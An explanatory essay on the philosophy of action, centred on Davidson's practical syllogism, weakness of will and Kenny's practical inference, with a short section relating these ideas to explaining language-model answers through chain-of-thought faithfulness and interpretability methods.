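# Can one reason explain a choice that weighed several?

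## What it means to explain an act by one reason

A reason for action is a consideration that bears on what someone does or should do, such as the fact that the shop closes at six or that a joke will embarrass a guest. People usually explain an action by naming one reason, even when the person who acted had thought about several. Often that is all the listener wants. Philosophers disagree about how much a single reason explains, and AI researchers face a similar difficulty when they try to explain why a language model gave one answer and not another.

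### A glance at a watch

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, uses a very plain example. Someone wants to know the time. He realises that he can find out by looking at his watch, so he looks. Following Aristotle, Davidson treats the desire and the belief as premises of an argument, which runs roughly like this:

- Any act of mine that lets me know the time is desirable.
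- Looking at my watch will let me know the time.
- So looking at my watch is desirable.

Philosophers call an argument of this form a practical syllogism. The first premise is general and expresses the desire. The second applies the first to the situation and expresses the belief. The conclusion is a judgement about the act, although for Aristotle, as Davidson reads him, the conclusion is the act itself, so a person with this desire and this belief simply looks.

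Davidson had already described such explanations in psychological terms in a 1963 essay. He argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. In the watch case, it consists of wanting to do something that will reveal the time and believing that looking at the watch will do so. Speakers rarely mention both the attitude and the belief, because a listener who hears one can infer the other.

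The favourable attitude can be almost anything that draws a person to an act, from a lifelong moral principle to a passing fancy. The person need not think the act is worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be a good idea, even as he gives in. So a primary reason can explain an act that the agent thought foolish.

A reason explains an act only when the act is described in certain ways. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. On Davidson's view, he has done one thing that can be described in several ways. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

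The two accounts of the watch case fit together. Davidson held that from any primary reason one can construct a syllogism which concludes that the act has something desirable about it. The syllogism is part of his analysis of what it is to act for a reason, and he did not mean that the agent had recited the premises to himself. The syllogism does not include the claim that this attitude and this belief caused the act, which the primary reason adds.

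### What Aristotle used the syllogism for

The practical syllogism, a term Aristotle did not use himself, appears in his short treatise on the motion of animals, where he asks how the soul moves the body in every creature that can move itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025), he offers it as an analogy. Just as thinking two premises together leads a person to draw a conclusion, a desire together with the perception of something within reach that would satisfy it leads an animal to move. One premise concerns the good and the other the possible. In his example, a person thinks that every human being should walk and that he is a human being, and he immediately walks. On this reading, the syllogism describes what triggers movement, both in a hungry animal that sees food and in a person who has deliberated. Aristotle is not using it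 to list the reasons an agent might have.

That entry follows Klaus Corcilius's interpretation and acknowledges that other scholars read the treatise differently. In *Praktische Syllogismen bei Aristoteles*, Corcilius distinguishes three contexts in which one could justifiably speak of practical syllogisms. The first is human deliberation, which is real reasoning but is not deductive and does not immediately lead to movement. The second is the triggering of animal motion, which only resembles deduction. The third is the explanation of a human action, after the fact, by its purpose. Many commentators instead attribute to Aristotle a single theory that covers both his biology and his ethics.

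Scholars also disagree about whether the practical syllogism ends in an action or a judgement. *De Motu Animalium and Practical Syllogism Revisited* argues, against Elizabeth Anscombe, Martha Nussbaum and Alejandro Vigo, that the treatise does not support the view that it ends in an action.

These disputes affect which criticisms of the syllogism are fair. If it models deliberation, leaving out conflicting desires is a serious fault. If it models only the moment when a desire sets the body moving, or the account someone gives afterwards, the same omission may be harmless.

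### Reasons for an act and the reason acted on

The word "reason" has at least two uses that are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophers now distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity in children, that is a normative reason to introduce it. But a corrupt finance minister might introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason is then the benefit to the company, not the reduction in obesity.

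Some writers add a third category of reason, which the entry illustrates with Shakespeare's Othello. Othello kills Desdemona in light of her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so the fact that explains the killing is that he believed she had not. Davidson identified motivating reasons with states of mind, a view that was dominant until about the end of the twentieth century but that only a minority now hold. Its critics point out that Othello thinks about Desdemona and what she has done, not about his own beliefs. They therefore take the reason to be what the agent believes, whether they class that as a fact or as a proposition. On either view, an agent can have several motivating reasons, and someone who explains the act can pick out one of them.

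Several reasons can bear on an act in different ways. A person might consider hoovering early in the morning because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. These are concurring reasons, since both favour the same act. The noise will also disturb another, very considerate neighbour, which is a competing reason because it favours not hoovering. Competing reasons need not feel like a struggle. Davidson counts as conflict any case in which an agent is aware of considerations that, taken alone, would lead to incompatible actions.

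Omitting a competing reason is a different mistake from omitting a concurring one. Suppose someone explains the early hoovering only by the lack of time later. If the neighbour is considerate, this leaves him out, although the person with the hoover may have thought hard about him. The explanation is then an incomplete account of the decision, but it may still name the right reason. If the neighbour is inconsiderate, the risk is greater. The person might have acted on both the lack of time and the wish to annoy him, or might have recognised both reasons and acted only on the wish to annoy. In that last case the explanation is false, even though the lack of time was a real reason for hoovering early.

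Philosophers commonly say that competing reasons have weight, meaning how strongly each counts for or against an act. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to, and one ought to keep quiet if the embarrassment outweighs the amusement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists doubts about how far this metaphor holds: whether reasons add up in any simple way, whether each keeps the same weight across contexts, and whether all of them are comparable.

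### Four tasks for an explanation

People who ask why someone acted may want different things, four of which matter here. A single reason can be good enough for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

An explanation can name a cause. Davidson argues for this from cases like the minister's, in which a person can have a reason for an act and perform it, but not for that reason. He thought causation was the only serious candidate for what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. We can name a cause without knowing a law. Anyone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke, though hardly anyone could calculate which blows will break which windows. The agent can also be wrong about the cause. Davidson describes someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to be rid of him, and who may be mistaken about which motive led to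 the poisoning.

Causation alone is not sufficient, however. Jeff Speaks (2004) discusses a later example of Davidson's in his lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A climber wants to be free of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. The desire and belief have to cause the movement in the right way, and it is hard to specify what that way is.

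A second task is to show what the agent saw in the act. Davidson required every explanation by reasons to identify some feature of the act that the agent wanted, valued or thought a duty. One reason is normally enough to meet this low standard, since there only has to be something to be said for the act from the agent's point of view. A drug or a muscle spasm can cause a movement without there being anything the agent saw in it.

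To reconstruct the deliberation, an explanation must also cover the considerations the agent took into account, including those against the act, and how they compared. There may have been no deliberation behind the glance at the watch, but there is behind most decisions of any importance. Davidson remarked that what people later present as *the* reason was often only one of many considerations at the time. He concluded that the practical syllogism can show that an act falls under one reason but cannot represent the weighing of competing reasons.

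The remaining task is to predict what the agent would do if the considerations changed. The desire and the belief in the watch case support some predictions. If the man came to think his watch had stopped, he would probably not look at it. But suppose he is listening to a friend's bad news, and a glance at his wrist would hurt her. Knowing that he wants the time is not enough to predict whether he will look, because that depends on how much he wants it and how much he minds hurting her. Davidson accepted this. He wrote that a theory that predicts action from reasons must find some way of evaluating the relative force of the agent's desires and beliefs, and that it cannot start from what a single desire would lead one to expect.

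How much a single reason explains also depends on which comparison the questioner has in mind. A contrastive explanation accounts for why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative. For example, a driver's desire to know the time explains why he looked at his watch rather than keeping his eyes on the road. It doesn't explain why he looked at his watch rather than asking his passenger, since asking would have satisfied the desire equally well. Explaining that choice requires a difference between the two options, such as the passenger being asleep. People who complain that an explanation leaves something out are therefore sometimes asking about a different comparison.

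### Explaining what a language model does

A language model produces text in response to a prompt. It is a neural network, a very large system of simple computing units whose connections have been adjusted in training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. Anyone can read it, and like a person's own account of a decision, it may mention one consideration or several. Researchers call it faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. A chain of thought can be sensible and relevant but unfaithful, much as the poisoner can sincerely give the wrong motive.

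Other researchers look inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a search for the mechanisms by which a model produces its behaviour. Researchers usually analyse the network in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that they read as standing for something, such as a vertical edge in a picture or a positive tone in a sentence. In early work on image models, a feature often seemed to correspond to a single unit of the network, but many researchers now think large models spread each feature over many units, in overlapping patterns. Finding a feature does not show that it affects the answer, so researchers intervene. In ablation, they remove or silence part of the network and see whether the behaviour changes. In steering, they push the internal activity in a chosen direction. These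 experiments bear most directly on the first task, naming a cause.

Researchers can't simply count the considerations at work in a neural network, because the same network can appear to contain a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on how they set up their tools. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into features, and they recommend judging each division by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether a model's answer depended on one consideration or three until someone chooses a level of detail.

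In the fourth method, researchers change only the prompt, adding, removing or strengthening one consideration at a time, and record how the answers shift. This gives the most direct evidence about prediction and can roughly measure a consideration's weight. It does not by itself show how the model gets from prompt to answer, since different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of responses. Williams and colleagues still want such behavioural studies to guide the search for mechanisms, because seeing where a model's behaviour breaks down can help researchers choose between rival hypotheses.

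Calling the considerations in a prompt or chain of thought the model's reasons is convenient, but it does not settle whether the model has beliefs or desires. A primary reason in Davidson's sense requires both, and a feature that represents something in the world may be neither. Williams and colleagues leave open whether the most advanced models have the cognitive states that lying would require. An experimenter can still establish that a consideration in the prompt changed the answer, and by how much, without deciding whether the model believed or wanted anything.

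## An act that is both forbidden and pleasant: Davidson's objection

Davidson raised the problem of competing reasons twice, and the second version is a much stronger objection to the practical syllogism. In 1963 he held only that a syllogism cannot represent the weighing of reasons. By 1970 he thought that when reasons compete, syllogisms with acceptable premises lead to contradictory conclusions.

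### A threat and what it explains

The earlier version is part of a reply to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré. They held that an ordinary causal claim implies a generalisation that similar causes have similar effects, and that an explanation by motive does not. A shopkeeper who opens the till because a robber threatens him might still refuse the next time. Hart and Honoré concluded that motives are not ordinary causes. A common answer was that rough laws connect threats with what people do, and that we could improve these laws by distinguishing kinds of threat and people with different beliefs and attitudes.

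Davidson agreed that motives are causes but thought this answer hopeless. The shopkeeper may be afraid, want to keep the day's takings and suspect that the gun is a toy. A more precise law about fear would still leave out the desire and the suspicion. Davidson concluded that the syllogism, which covers only one reason, was the wrong model both for a science that predicts action and for an account of how people ought to evaluate their options.

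It can still be true that the shopkeeper opened the till because of the threat. Davidson argues that a causal claim does not need a law stated in the same terms. He imagines that one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 and another reports, on page 13, the catastrophe it caused. Nobody would look for a law connecting page 5 events with page 13 events, and he thinks it only slightly less ridiculous to look for one connecting hurricanes with catastrophes. Some law must cover the two events, but it may use quite different concepts. In the same way, "the threat" can correctly name the cause of what the shopkeeper did without letting us predict what he will do next time.

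Davidson's 1963 syllogisms could not contradict each other, because each concluded only that an act had something desirable about it, and an act can easily have both desirable and undesirable characteristics. Elizabeth Anscombe, who took the practical syllogism to represent actual reasoning, needed the stronger conclusion that the act is desirable. Davidson next examined conclusions that an act is better or worse than the alternative, which can contradict each other because the act cannot be both.

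### Two arguments about one act

The second version appears in Davidson's essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" Philosophers use "weakness of will", or the Greek word *akrasia*, for acting against one's own better judgement. Davidson prefers "incontinence". By his definition, someone acts incontinently if he does something intentionally, believes he could do something else, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered.

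Such acts seem common, but two plausible principles appear to rule them out. The first is that if people believe they are free to do either of two things, and they intentionally do one of them, they will do the one they want more. The second is that if people judge one thing to be better than another, they want it more. Davidson found both principles self-evident, and he was also certain that incontinent acts occur. He suspected that the conflict came from a mistaken picture of practical reasoning, the one in the watch example.

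Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, had used this picture to describe an incontinent man. The man is considering an act of fornication, that is, sex outside marriage, and there is an argument on each side:

| The side of reason | The side of lust |
|---|---|
| No act of fornication is lawful. | Whatever is pleasant should be pursued. |
| This would be an act of fornication. | This would be pleasant. |
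| So this act is not lawful. | So this act should be pursued. |

Davidson restates the two conclusions as comparisons. On the side of reason, refraining is better than going ahead, while on the side of lust, going ahead is better. Two things cannot each be better than the other, so the conclusions contradict each other. Valid arguments with true premises cannot have contradictory conclusions, so either one of the four premises is false or the premises do not have the form they seem to have.

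Davidson admits that he goes beyond Aquinas in rewriting the conclusions. Aquinas's original wording contains no formal contradiction, since a burglar might well think that robbing a house is both unlawful and the thing to do. Aquinas also doesn't have the man draw both conclusions. In the passage Davidson quotes, passion hinders the man from reasoning under the first principle, and while it lasts he concludes only under the second. Aquinas therefore used the two syllogisms to describe how one consideration can drive another out of a person's thinking. This account of the man is consistent and less one-sided than the one either syllogism gives alone.

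But it does not cover someone who keeps both considerations clearly in mind. Davidson cites J. L. Austin's story of a dinner with exactly one portion of ice cream per guest. Austin takes two, perhaps against his principles, but he succumbs calmly, without snatching or gobbling. The contradiction can also arise for people who do the right thing, because someone who resists a temptation has reasons on both sides too. And it can arise without temptation, as when a lie would save a life, or when keeping a promise to one person means breaking one to another.

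### Solutions that Davidson rejected

The contradiction would disappear if sound principles never conflicted. Utilitarians can say this, because they recognise a single principle with no exceptions. Other philosophers accept several principles and add a higher one that settles which takes precedence. Davidson points out that this also amounts to a single principle, since one can combine the principles and their ranking into one long one. He openly declines to argue against this solution, saying only that he does not believe anyone can accept it once they understand its implications, and that reasons for acting are irreducibly multiple.

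A committed utilitarian has no reason to be persuaded by that. But the utilitarian's syllogism would not represent weighing either. Suppose the one principle is that we should do whatever produces the most happiness. The second premise must then state that this act produces the most happiness, and someone has to finish weighing all the act's good and bad effects before asserting it.

Another familiar solution uses the phrase "prima facie", which moral philosophers apply to considerations that count for or against an act without settling the matter. On this view, refraining and going ahead are each prima facie better than the other. These conclusions are compatible, but together they mean only that there is something to be said for each option. Davidson objects that this is probably true of any act, so it can hardly be the sum of our moral wisdom about a situation. His objection still applies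 if the phrase governs the whole sentence, as in "prima facie, refraining is better", instead of forming part of the predicate.

This account lacks a step in which the agent considers both sides together. Davidson finds a hint of it in two traditional images of inner conflict, though he calls both absurd. In one, reason and passion fight until one wins. This leaves no room for weighing considerations, and it is hard to see how we could blame the person for the outcome. In the other, a third figure, the will, judges between them. This image suggests a third argument, which has all four of Aquinas's premises and concludes that the act is wrong. An agent needs some such argument because he has to know how the reasons add up as well as what they are. But it is not a syllogism, since the conclusion does not follow logically from the premises. It also leaves in place the original argument on the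 side of lust, whose conclusion still contradicts the new one.

### The barometer and the red sky

Davidson took his solution from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who had studied a similar problem about evidence. Suppose that it will almost certainly rain when the barometer falls, and that it will almost certainly stay dry when the sky is red at night. One evening the barometer is falling and the sky is red. If we treat each generalisation as the first premise of a syllogism, we can conclude that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't.

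"Almost certainly" describes the connection between the evidence and the weather, and the mistake is to treat it as part of the conclusion. A falling barometer makes rain probable, which Davidson would write as *pr*(rain, falling barometer). A red sky makes dry weather probable. Both statements can be true on the same evening. A forecaster wants to know what is probable given all the evidence, and the separate statements don't determine that, even with numbers in them. If it rained on 80 of the last 100 evenings with a falling barometer and on 30 of the last 100 with a red sky, and ten evenings had both, it could have rained on all ten or on none.

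Moral principles, on this proposal, work in the same way. "Lying is wrong" means that an act's being a lie makes it, prima facie, wrong. The phrase now expresses a relation between a judgement and its grounds, which Davidson abbreviates to *pf*. If *a* is refraining and *b* is going ahead, the two sides of Aquinas's example become:

- *pf*(*a* is better than *b*, *b* is an act of fornication and *a* is not)
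- *pf*(*b* is better than *a*, *b* is pleasant and *a* is not)

These no more contradict each other than the remark that one flat is cheaper contradicts the remark that the other is lighter.

Caorsi (2005), in *La teoría davidsoniana de la akrasia*, explains why the change of form matters. If an act falls under a universal principle, we can detach a conclusion about the act from its grounds. If all fornication is wrong and this is fornication, then this act is wrong, however we describe it. But a reason bears on an act only under certain descriptions, as in the case of the man who alerted a prowler. The *pf* relation blocks detachment, so every judgement that uses it keeps its grounds.

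An agent who goes on weighing may reach an all-things-considered judgement, whose grounds include everything he holds relevant. Davidson calls these grounds *e* and writes the judgement as *pf*(*a* is better than *b*, *e*). "All things" has to mean all that the agent knows, believes or values, because if it meant all truths, the judgement would imply that *a* simply is better. The judgement is still relative to its grounds, however many there are. To act, the agent must also make the unconditional judgement that *a* is better than *b*, which is not relative to any grounds. Davidson connects only this judgement directly with action.

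The gap between the two judgements is easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) illustrates it with Hercule Poirot, who may observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty.

Because logic does not commit the agent to acting on his overall judgement, Davidson adds a rule for rational people, the principle of continence, which tells them to perform the action they judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available. He models it on a rule for evidence that Hempel and Rudolf Carnap had defended, which tells us to believe whatever hypothesis the total available evidence supports. Someone who breaks the principle is irrational, because he goes against his own best judgement, but he does not contradict himself.

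### Getting up to brush one's teeth

Davidson's example of breaking this principle involves no lust and little pleasure. He has just settled into bed after a hard day when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. His health is a reason to get up. But his teeth are strong, and decay is slow at his age. Getting up will also spoil his calm and may keep him from sleeping well. All things considered, he judges it better to stay in bed. Yet the feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he wearily gets up and brushes his teeth.

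Davidson chose this example because discussions of weakness of will usually describe people who fail to do their duty. Here the man acts from a sense of duty, against his better judgement. In Davidson's notation, he holds *pf*(staying in bed is better than brushing, *e*), but he acts on the unconditional judgement that brushing is better. The two judgements are consistent because only the first is relative to grounds (*e*).

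Suppose someone asks the man why he got up, and he answers that he wanted to look after his teeth. This answer is true, and it gives both the reason he acted on and what he saw in the act. But anyone who hears it will probably assume that he thought brushing was the better course, when he thought the opposite. Listing all his reasons with the importance he gave to each would not be enough either, because someone who knew only that list would expect him to stay in bed. The case requires a distinction that Davidson draws in the introduction to his essays. The reason that is strongest as a cause need not be the one that the agent considers the strongest grounds for acting. The man has a reason for brushing his teeth but no reason for letting it prevail over his better reasons for staying in bed.

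Davidson's example works only if the man did not change his mind on the way to the bathroom. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, asks why we should trust what people say they judge over what they do. Perhaps they revise their judgement just before acting and return to it afterwards. He answers with the example of a divorce lawyer who knows that she has overwhelming reasons to keep her client's stories private, tells one at a party and immediately regrets it. If she had changed her mind, she would have dropped a stable and well-founded judgement for reasons she could see were bad, then taken it up again with no new evidence, which would be at least as irrational as acting against it. The argument is weaker for the man in bed, who reached his judgement only moments before and may not have regretted brushing his teeth. Davidson can stipulate that the man did not change his mind, but an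 observer would find it hard to tell.

### What the second essay gave up

Looking back in his introduction, Davidson says that this essay rejects his 1963 view that the reasons for an act, once put into words, are deductively related to the proposition that corresponds to the act. His later essay "Intending" (1978) clarifies how much of the earlier account survives.

Davidson considers someone who wants to eat something sweet. Suppose we express this desire as the principle that any act of eating something sweet is desirable, and add that eating poison is undesirable. Eating a poisonous sweet is then both desirable and undesirable, so the contradiction arises without any moral principle. Davidson therefore says that the desire gives the agent only a prima facie judgement that eating the sweet is desirable in so far as it is sweet. From this desire and the belief that the thing is sweet, we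 can deduce that the act has a feature in its favour, but not that it is worth doing. An agent who eats the sweet also judges that its sweetness is enough to act on and that nothing else outweighs it.

We can still deduce enough to explain many acts. In another of Davidson's examples, someone adds sage to a stew intending to improve the taste. To explain this, we need only the cook's wish for a tastier stew and his belief that sage would make it so, provided that they caused the act in the right way. Davidson warns that knowing the intention does not let us reconstruct the reasoning. The cook may also have wondered whether a guest dislikes sage, and we would not know how he got from these considerations to his decision.

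The essay also covers intentions that nobody carries out, like that of a person who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts. Davidson identifies such an intention with an unconditional judgement in favour of a future act, made in light of the agent's beliefs about what will happen. Wants correspond to prima facie judgements. Davidson says he would like to go to London next week but does not intend to go, because it would interfere with things he wants more. This limits what we can learn from an explanation of someone's trip that mentions only a want. The traveller must have had that want, but he could have had the same want and stayed at home.

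### How the reasons add up

The *pf* relation gives weighing a place in practical reasoning but provides no method for doing it. Davidson acknowledges that he knows of no general formula for working out what several considerations support together from what each supports separately. He thinks moral reasoning is no worse off in this respect than weather forecasting. For the verdict on Aquinas's example, he cites Aquinas as his authority on how the reasons add up.

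Caorsi finds it odd that, in the new notation, only the judgement the agent should not act on follows logically from its grounds. That judgement, on the side of lust, follows because it does little more than restate its premises. The all-things-considered judgement does not follow from the full set of reasons, so as far as the logic goes, the agent could have considered the same reasons and reached the opposite verdict. Later philosophers have tried to fill this gap with numerical weights or with rules about which reasons override others.

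Caorsi also suspects that Davidson rejects detachment but then relies on it. When someone acts for a reason *r*, Davidson says, he accepts *r*, holds that *r* favours *a* over *b*, and for that reason judges that *a* is better than *b*. This looks very much like the inference that the new notation was supposed to block. Caorsi uses "Intending" to reply on Davidson's behalf that an agent who acts on *r* both accepts it and takes it to be enough to act on. This reply removes the inconsistency, but the agent was weighing his reasons to decide whether *r* was enough, and the notation only records his answer.

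### Can an all-things-considered judgement be conditional?

Paul Grice and Judith Baker attacked the central distinction in 1985. Henden (2006), in *The role of all things considered judgements in practical deliberation*, sets out their argument and tries to answer it. Grice and Baker first hold that to judge something all things considered, an agent must believe that she has taken account of every relevant reason she has, and that she has looked for more as far as the situation required. They call such a judgement optimal.

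Judgements that are conditional in the way probability judgements are should be defeasible, meaning that a new consideration can overturn them even though every earlier premise remains true. But if a further reason overturned a judgement that the agent had taken to be optimal, it would show that the judgement had not been optimal, so one of her premises was false. Grice and Baker conclude that an all-things-considered judgement is not defeasible and therefore not conditional. An agent who makes one has already judged unconditionally that the act is better.

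If Grice and Baker are right, the man in bed contradicts himself when he judges that brushing is better. They compare such a person to Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts a premise and accepts that a conclusion follows from it, but still refuses to draw the conclusion. People rarely make such a gross error. Grice and Baker think it far more plausible that weak-willed people reach the right conclusion and then fail to act on it.

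Their argument depends on the moment of decision, because that is when weakness of will occurs. An agent who believes at that moment that no reason is missing, and that she need look no further, has little left to be undecided about. Her judgement is still open to defeat in the sense that a fact she could not have known today might overturn it tomorrow, but that would not show that she neglected anything today.

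Davidson replied that his distinction is compatible with other ways of understanding "all things considered". Henden finds two candidates in Davidson's work. On the first, the agent judges *a* better relative to *r*, and *r* is in fact the total of the relevant reasons available to her. But she might not realise this and might think she had left something out, in which case she would not be judging all things considered. The second adds that she believes *r* is the total. Even then, she might think the total inadequate and want to enquire further. Henden concludes that the idea of optimality improves on both.

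He tries to keep it without accepting that the judgement is unconditional, using a distinction from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A first-order reason counts for or against an act, as rain is a reason to take an umbrella. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on other reasons. Suppose a friend sends Smith an investment offer, with documents that contain all the available information, and Smith must decide that evening. He studies the documents and judges that accepting would be best. But he has had a couple of glasses of wine, and although he feels only faintly drunk, he distrusts his judgement. The wine is a reason for Smith not to act on his assessment, though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good. Henden thinks Smith can rationally decline to decide. Smith's all-things-considered judgement can then be defeated even though he overlooked no reason for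 or against the investment.

Henden acknowledges that, on this solution, the principle of continence is no longer a universal rule of rationality, because Smith can reasonably break it. It is also doubtful that the solution answers Grice and Baker. By Henden's own account, the wine defeats the step from judging to acting but leaves Smith's comparison of the options unchanged. Grice and Baker could agree and still maintain that Smith has judged without qualification that accepting is better, and has a good reason not to rely on that judgement tonight.

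The case of Huckleberry Finn gives another reason to doubt the principle. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers argue that such a person may be acting rationally, because the judgement he fails to follow is a bad one. In reaching it, Huck gives great importance to the owner's property rights and ignores his own affection for Jim. Defenders can reply that his thinking is still faulty if he ignores his own conclusion, even when the result is good. Tenenbaum doubts that we can be sure Huck ever reached that conclusion. Either way, if affection for Jim moved him although he left it out of his deliberation, a perfect record of the deliberation would not contain the reason for what he did.

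### Acting against an unconditional judgement

Davidson's principles allow people to act against an all-things-considered judgement but never, freely and intentionally, against an unconditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early with a clear head. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. On Davidson's account, Sam has judged only that abstaining is better relative to his reasons, and his drinking shows that he unconditionally judges drinking to be better. The story gives no evidence of this unconditional judgement, so the only reason to attribute it to Sam is Davidson's theory.

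Henden (2004), in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, reports a related complaint, that the account makes Sam too irrational. If someone believed that, on all the evidence, smoking probably causes cancer, and concluded from this that it probably does not, we would think him mad. Yet the weak-willed drinker supposedly moves from "on all my reasons, abstaining is better" to "drinking is better". It seems more natural to say that he reasoned well and failed to act accordingly. Davidson can answer in part that the drinker does not infer the second judgement from the first, because he allows that a person's beliefs and values may cause a judgement that they do not support. But this does not make it any more likely that Sam judges drinking to be better.

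People also act without judging one option better than another. In another of Bratman's cases, which Henden discusses, a man can stop at either of two bookshops on his way home but not both. He finds them equally attractive, and he will still choose one. Henden proposes that an agent may conclude only that an act is worth doing, meaning good enough to perform. On his view, the agent may reach this conclusion from a small part of the relevant reasons, without weighing them against the reasons for anything else. Each bookshop can be worth visiting in this sense. If asked why he stopped at the one he chose, the man can truthfully say that he wanted a book. That explains why he went to a bookshop, but he had no reason for choosing that one over the other.

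## Catching a train: the practical syllogism defended

The man choosing between two bookshops could say what he went in for, though he had no reason to prefer either shop. Some philosophers think a practical syllogism need only show what an action was for. On their view, Davidson could derive a contradiction from Aquinas's example only because he gave the arguments stronger conclusions than practical arguments have.

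### The 2.30 to London

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a logic of practical reasoning in "Practical Inference", an article of 1966, and returned to it in his book *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, take an example from the later text. It runs roughly like this:

- I am to be in London at 4.15.
- The 2.30 will get me there by then if I catch it.
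- So I'll catch the 2.30.

Atkinson and colleagues add a story in which the traveller is in Liverpool and wants to reach London in time to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave for Australia indefinitely. Suppose he now remembers that a hospital is going to ring him at his desk at three with news of his mother. His premises are still true. He has to be in London, and the train will get him there. But he can no longer simply conclude that he will catch it.

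The new premise has overturned the inference, so the inference is defeasible, unlike a deduction. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him. But defeasibility is not unique to practical reasoning. *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning* argues that it is also characteristic of the norms of theoretical reasoning, and Davidson's forecaster, who expects rain when the barometer falls, has to reconsider when he sees a red sky.

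Atkinson and colleagues give three reasons why someone could accept the premises about the train but reject the conclusion. There may be another way to reach London. Catching the train may rule out something the traveller wants more, such as taking the call. Or it may have side effects bad enough to make him give up the goal.

The traveller's alternatives depend on how he describes his goal. If it is to be in London in time, he could drive. If it is to see his friend, he could go straight to Heathrow and say goodbye at the airport. If his concern is the friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough. Someone who explains the journey by a single reason may have any of these goals in mind, and each goal has different alternatives to compare with the journey.

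### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

The rules of ordinary logic never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Kenny wanted rules that never lead from a plan that satisfies our desires to one that does not, and he called the property they preserve satisfactoriness. As Small (2022) explains in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, goals and practical conclusions are what Kenny calls fiats, which lay down how things are to be. We can satisfy a fiat or fail to satisfy it, whereas a statement is true or false. Small marks fiats with an exclamation mark, so "I am in London at 4.15!" is the fiat that corresponds to the statement "I am in London at 4.15".

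Kenny obtained his rules by running ordinary logic backwards. "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so anyone who starts from the fiat "I hug someone!" may conclude "I hug Fred!", because hugging Fred is one way to satisfy it. Most practical arguments also need facts. The rule is then that *p*! follows from the goal *q*! and a fact *r* whenever *p* and *r* together entail *q*. In the train example:

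- *q* is "I am in London at 4.15"
- *r* is "if I catch the 2.30, I am in London at 4.15"
- *p* is "I catch the 2.30"

Since *p* and *r* entail *q*, the traveller may conclude *p*!.

The same rule explains why the inference lapses. A plan is satisfactory only in relation to certain goals. When the traveller adds the goal "I take the call at my desk at three!", his plan must secure both goals, and catching the 2.30 secures only one. A new fact alone would not make the inference lapse, since *p* and *r* entail *q* whatever else is true. The hospital's plan to ring at three does not count against catching the train until the traveller wants to take the call.

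This removes the contradiction that Davidson derived. In Aquinas's example, going ahead is satisfactory relative to the goal of pleasure, and refraining is satisfactory relative to the goal of doing nothing unlawful. Both claims can be true, just as both of Davidson's *pf* judgements can, and neither implies that one act is better than the other. Mitchell (1990), in *Validity and Practical Reasoning*, similarly points out that each of two acts might be reasonable even though doing both would not be. He compares this with possibility. The traveller could spend the whole afternoon in Liverpool or in London, but not both.

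Kenny's logic is little help, however, to someone who has both goals. Neither going ahead nor refraining satisfies both, so neither conclusion follows. If no other act would satisfy them either, the logic yields no plan that anyone could carry out. It also treats all goals alike. If the traveller would like a window seat and adds this to his goals, a train with only aisle seats left is no longer satisfactory, even if the alternative is missing his friend.

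People often settle a conflict between goals by giving up the less important one, but Kenny's rules don't cover this. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) proposes a looser standard, under which a rational plan should satisfy at least some important ends and rule out as few as possible. This would let the traveller take an aisle seat. It would help him choose between his friend and the hospital only if he already knew which was more important. Later systems, such as John Horty's default rules, are meant to represent this kind of priority.

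### What the act is good for

Anscombe, who had written about practical reasoning in *Intention* (1957), discussed Kenny's proposal in a later essay, also called "Practical Inference". Small reports three objections. Kenny's rules exclude reasoning to a step that is necessary but not sufficient. The traveller must buy a ticket, but buying one will not by itself get him to London, so the rules do not let him conclude that he will buy one. The rules also allow absurd conclusions. If catching the train would satisfy his goal, so would catching it and throwing his luggage out of the window.

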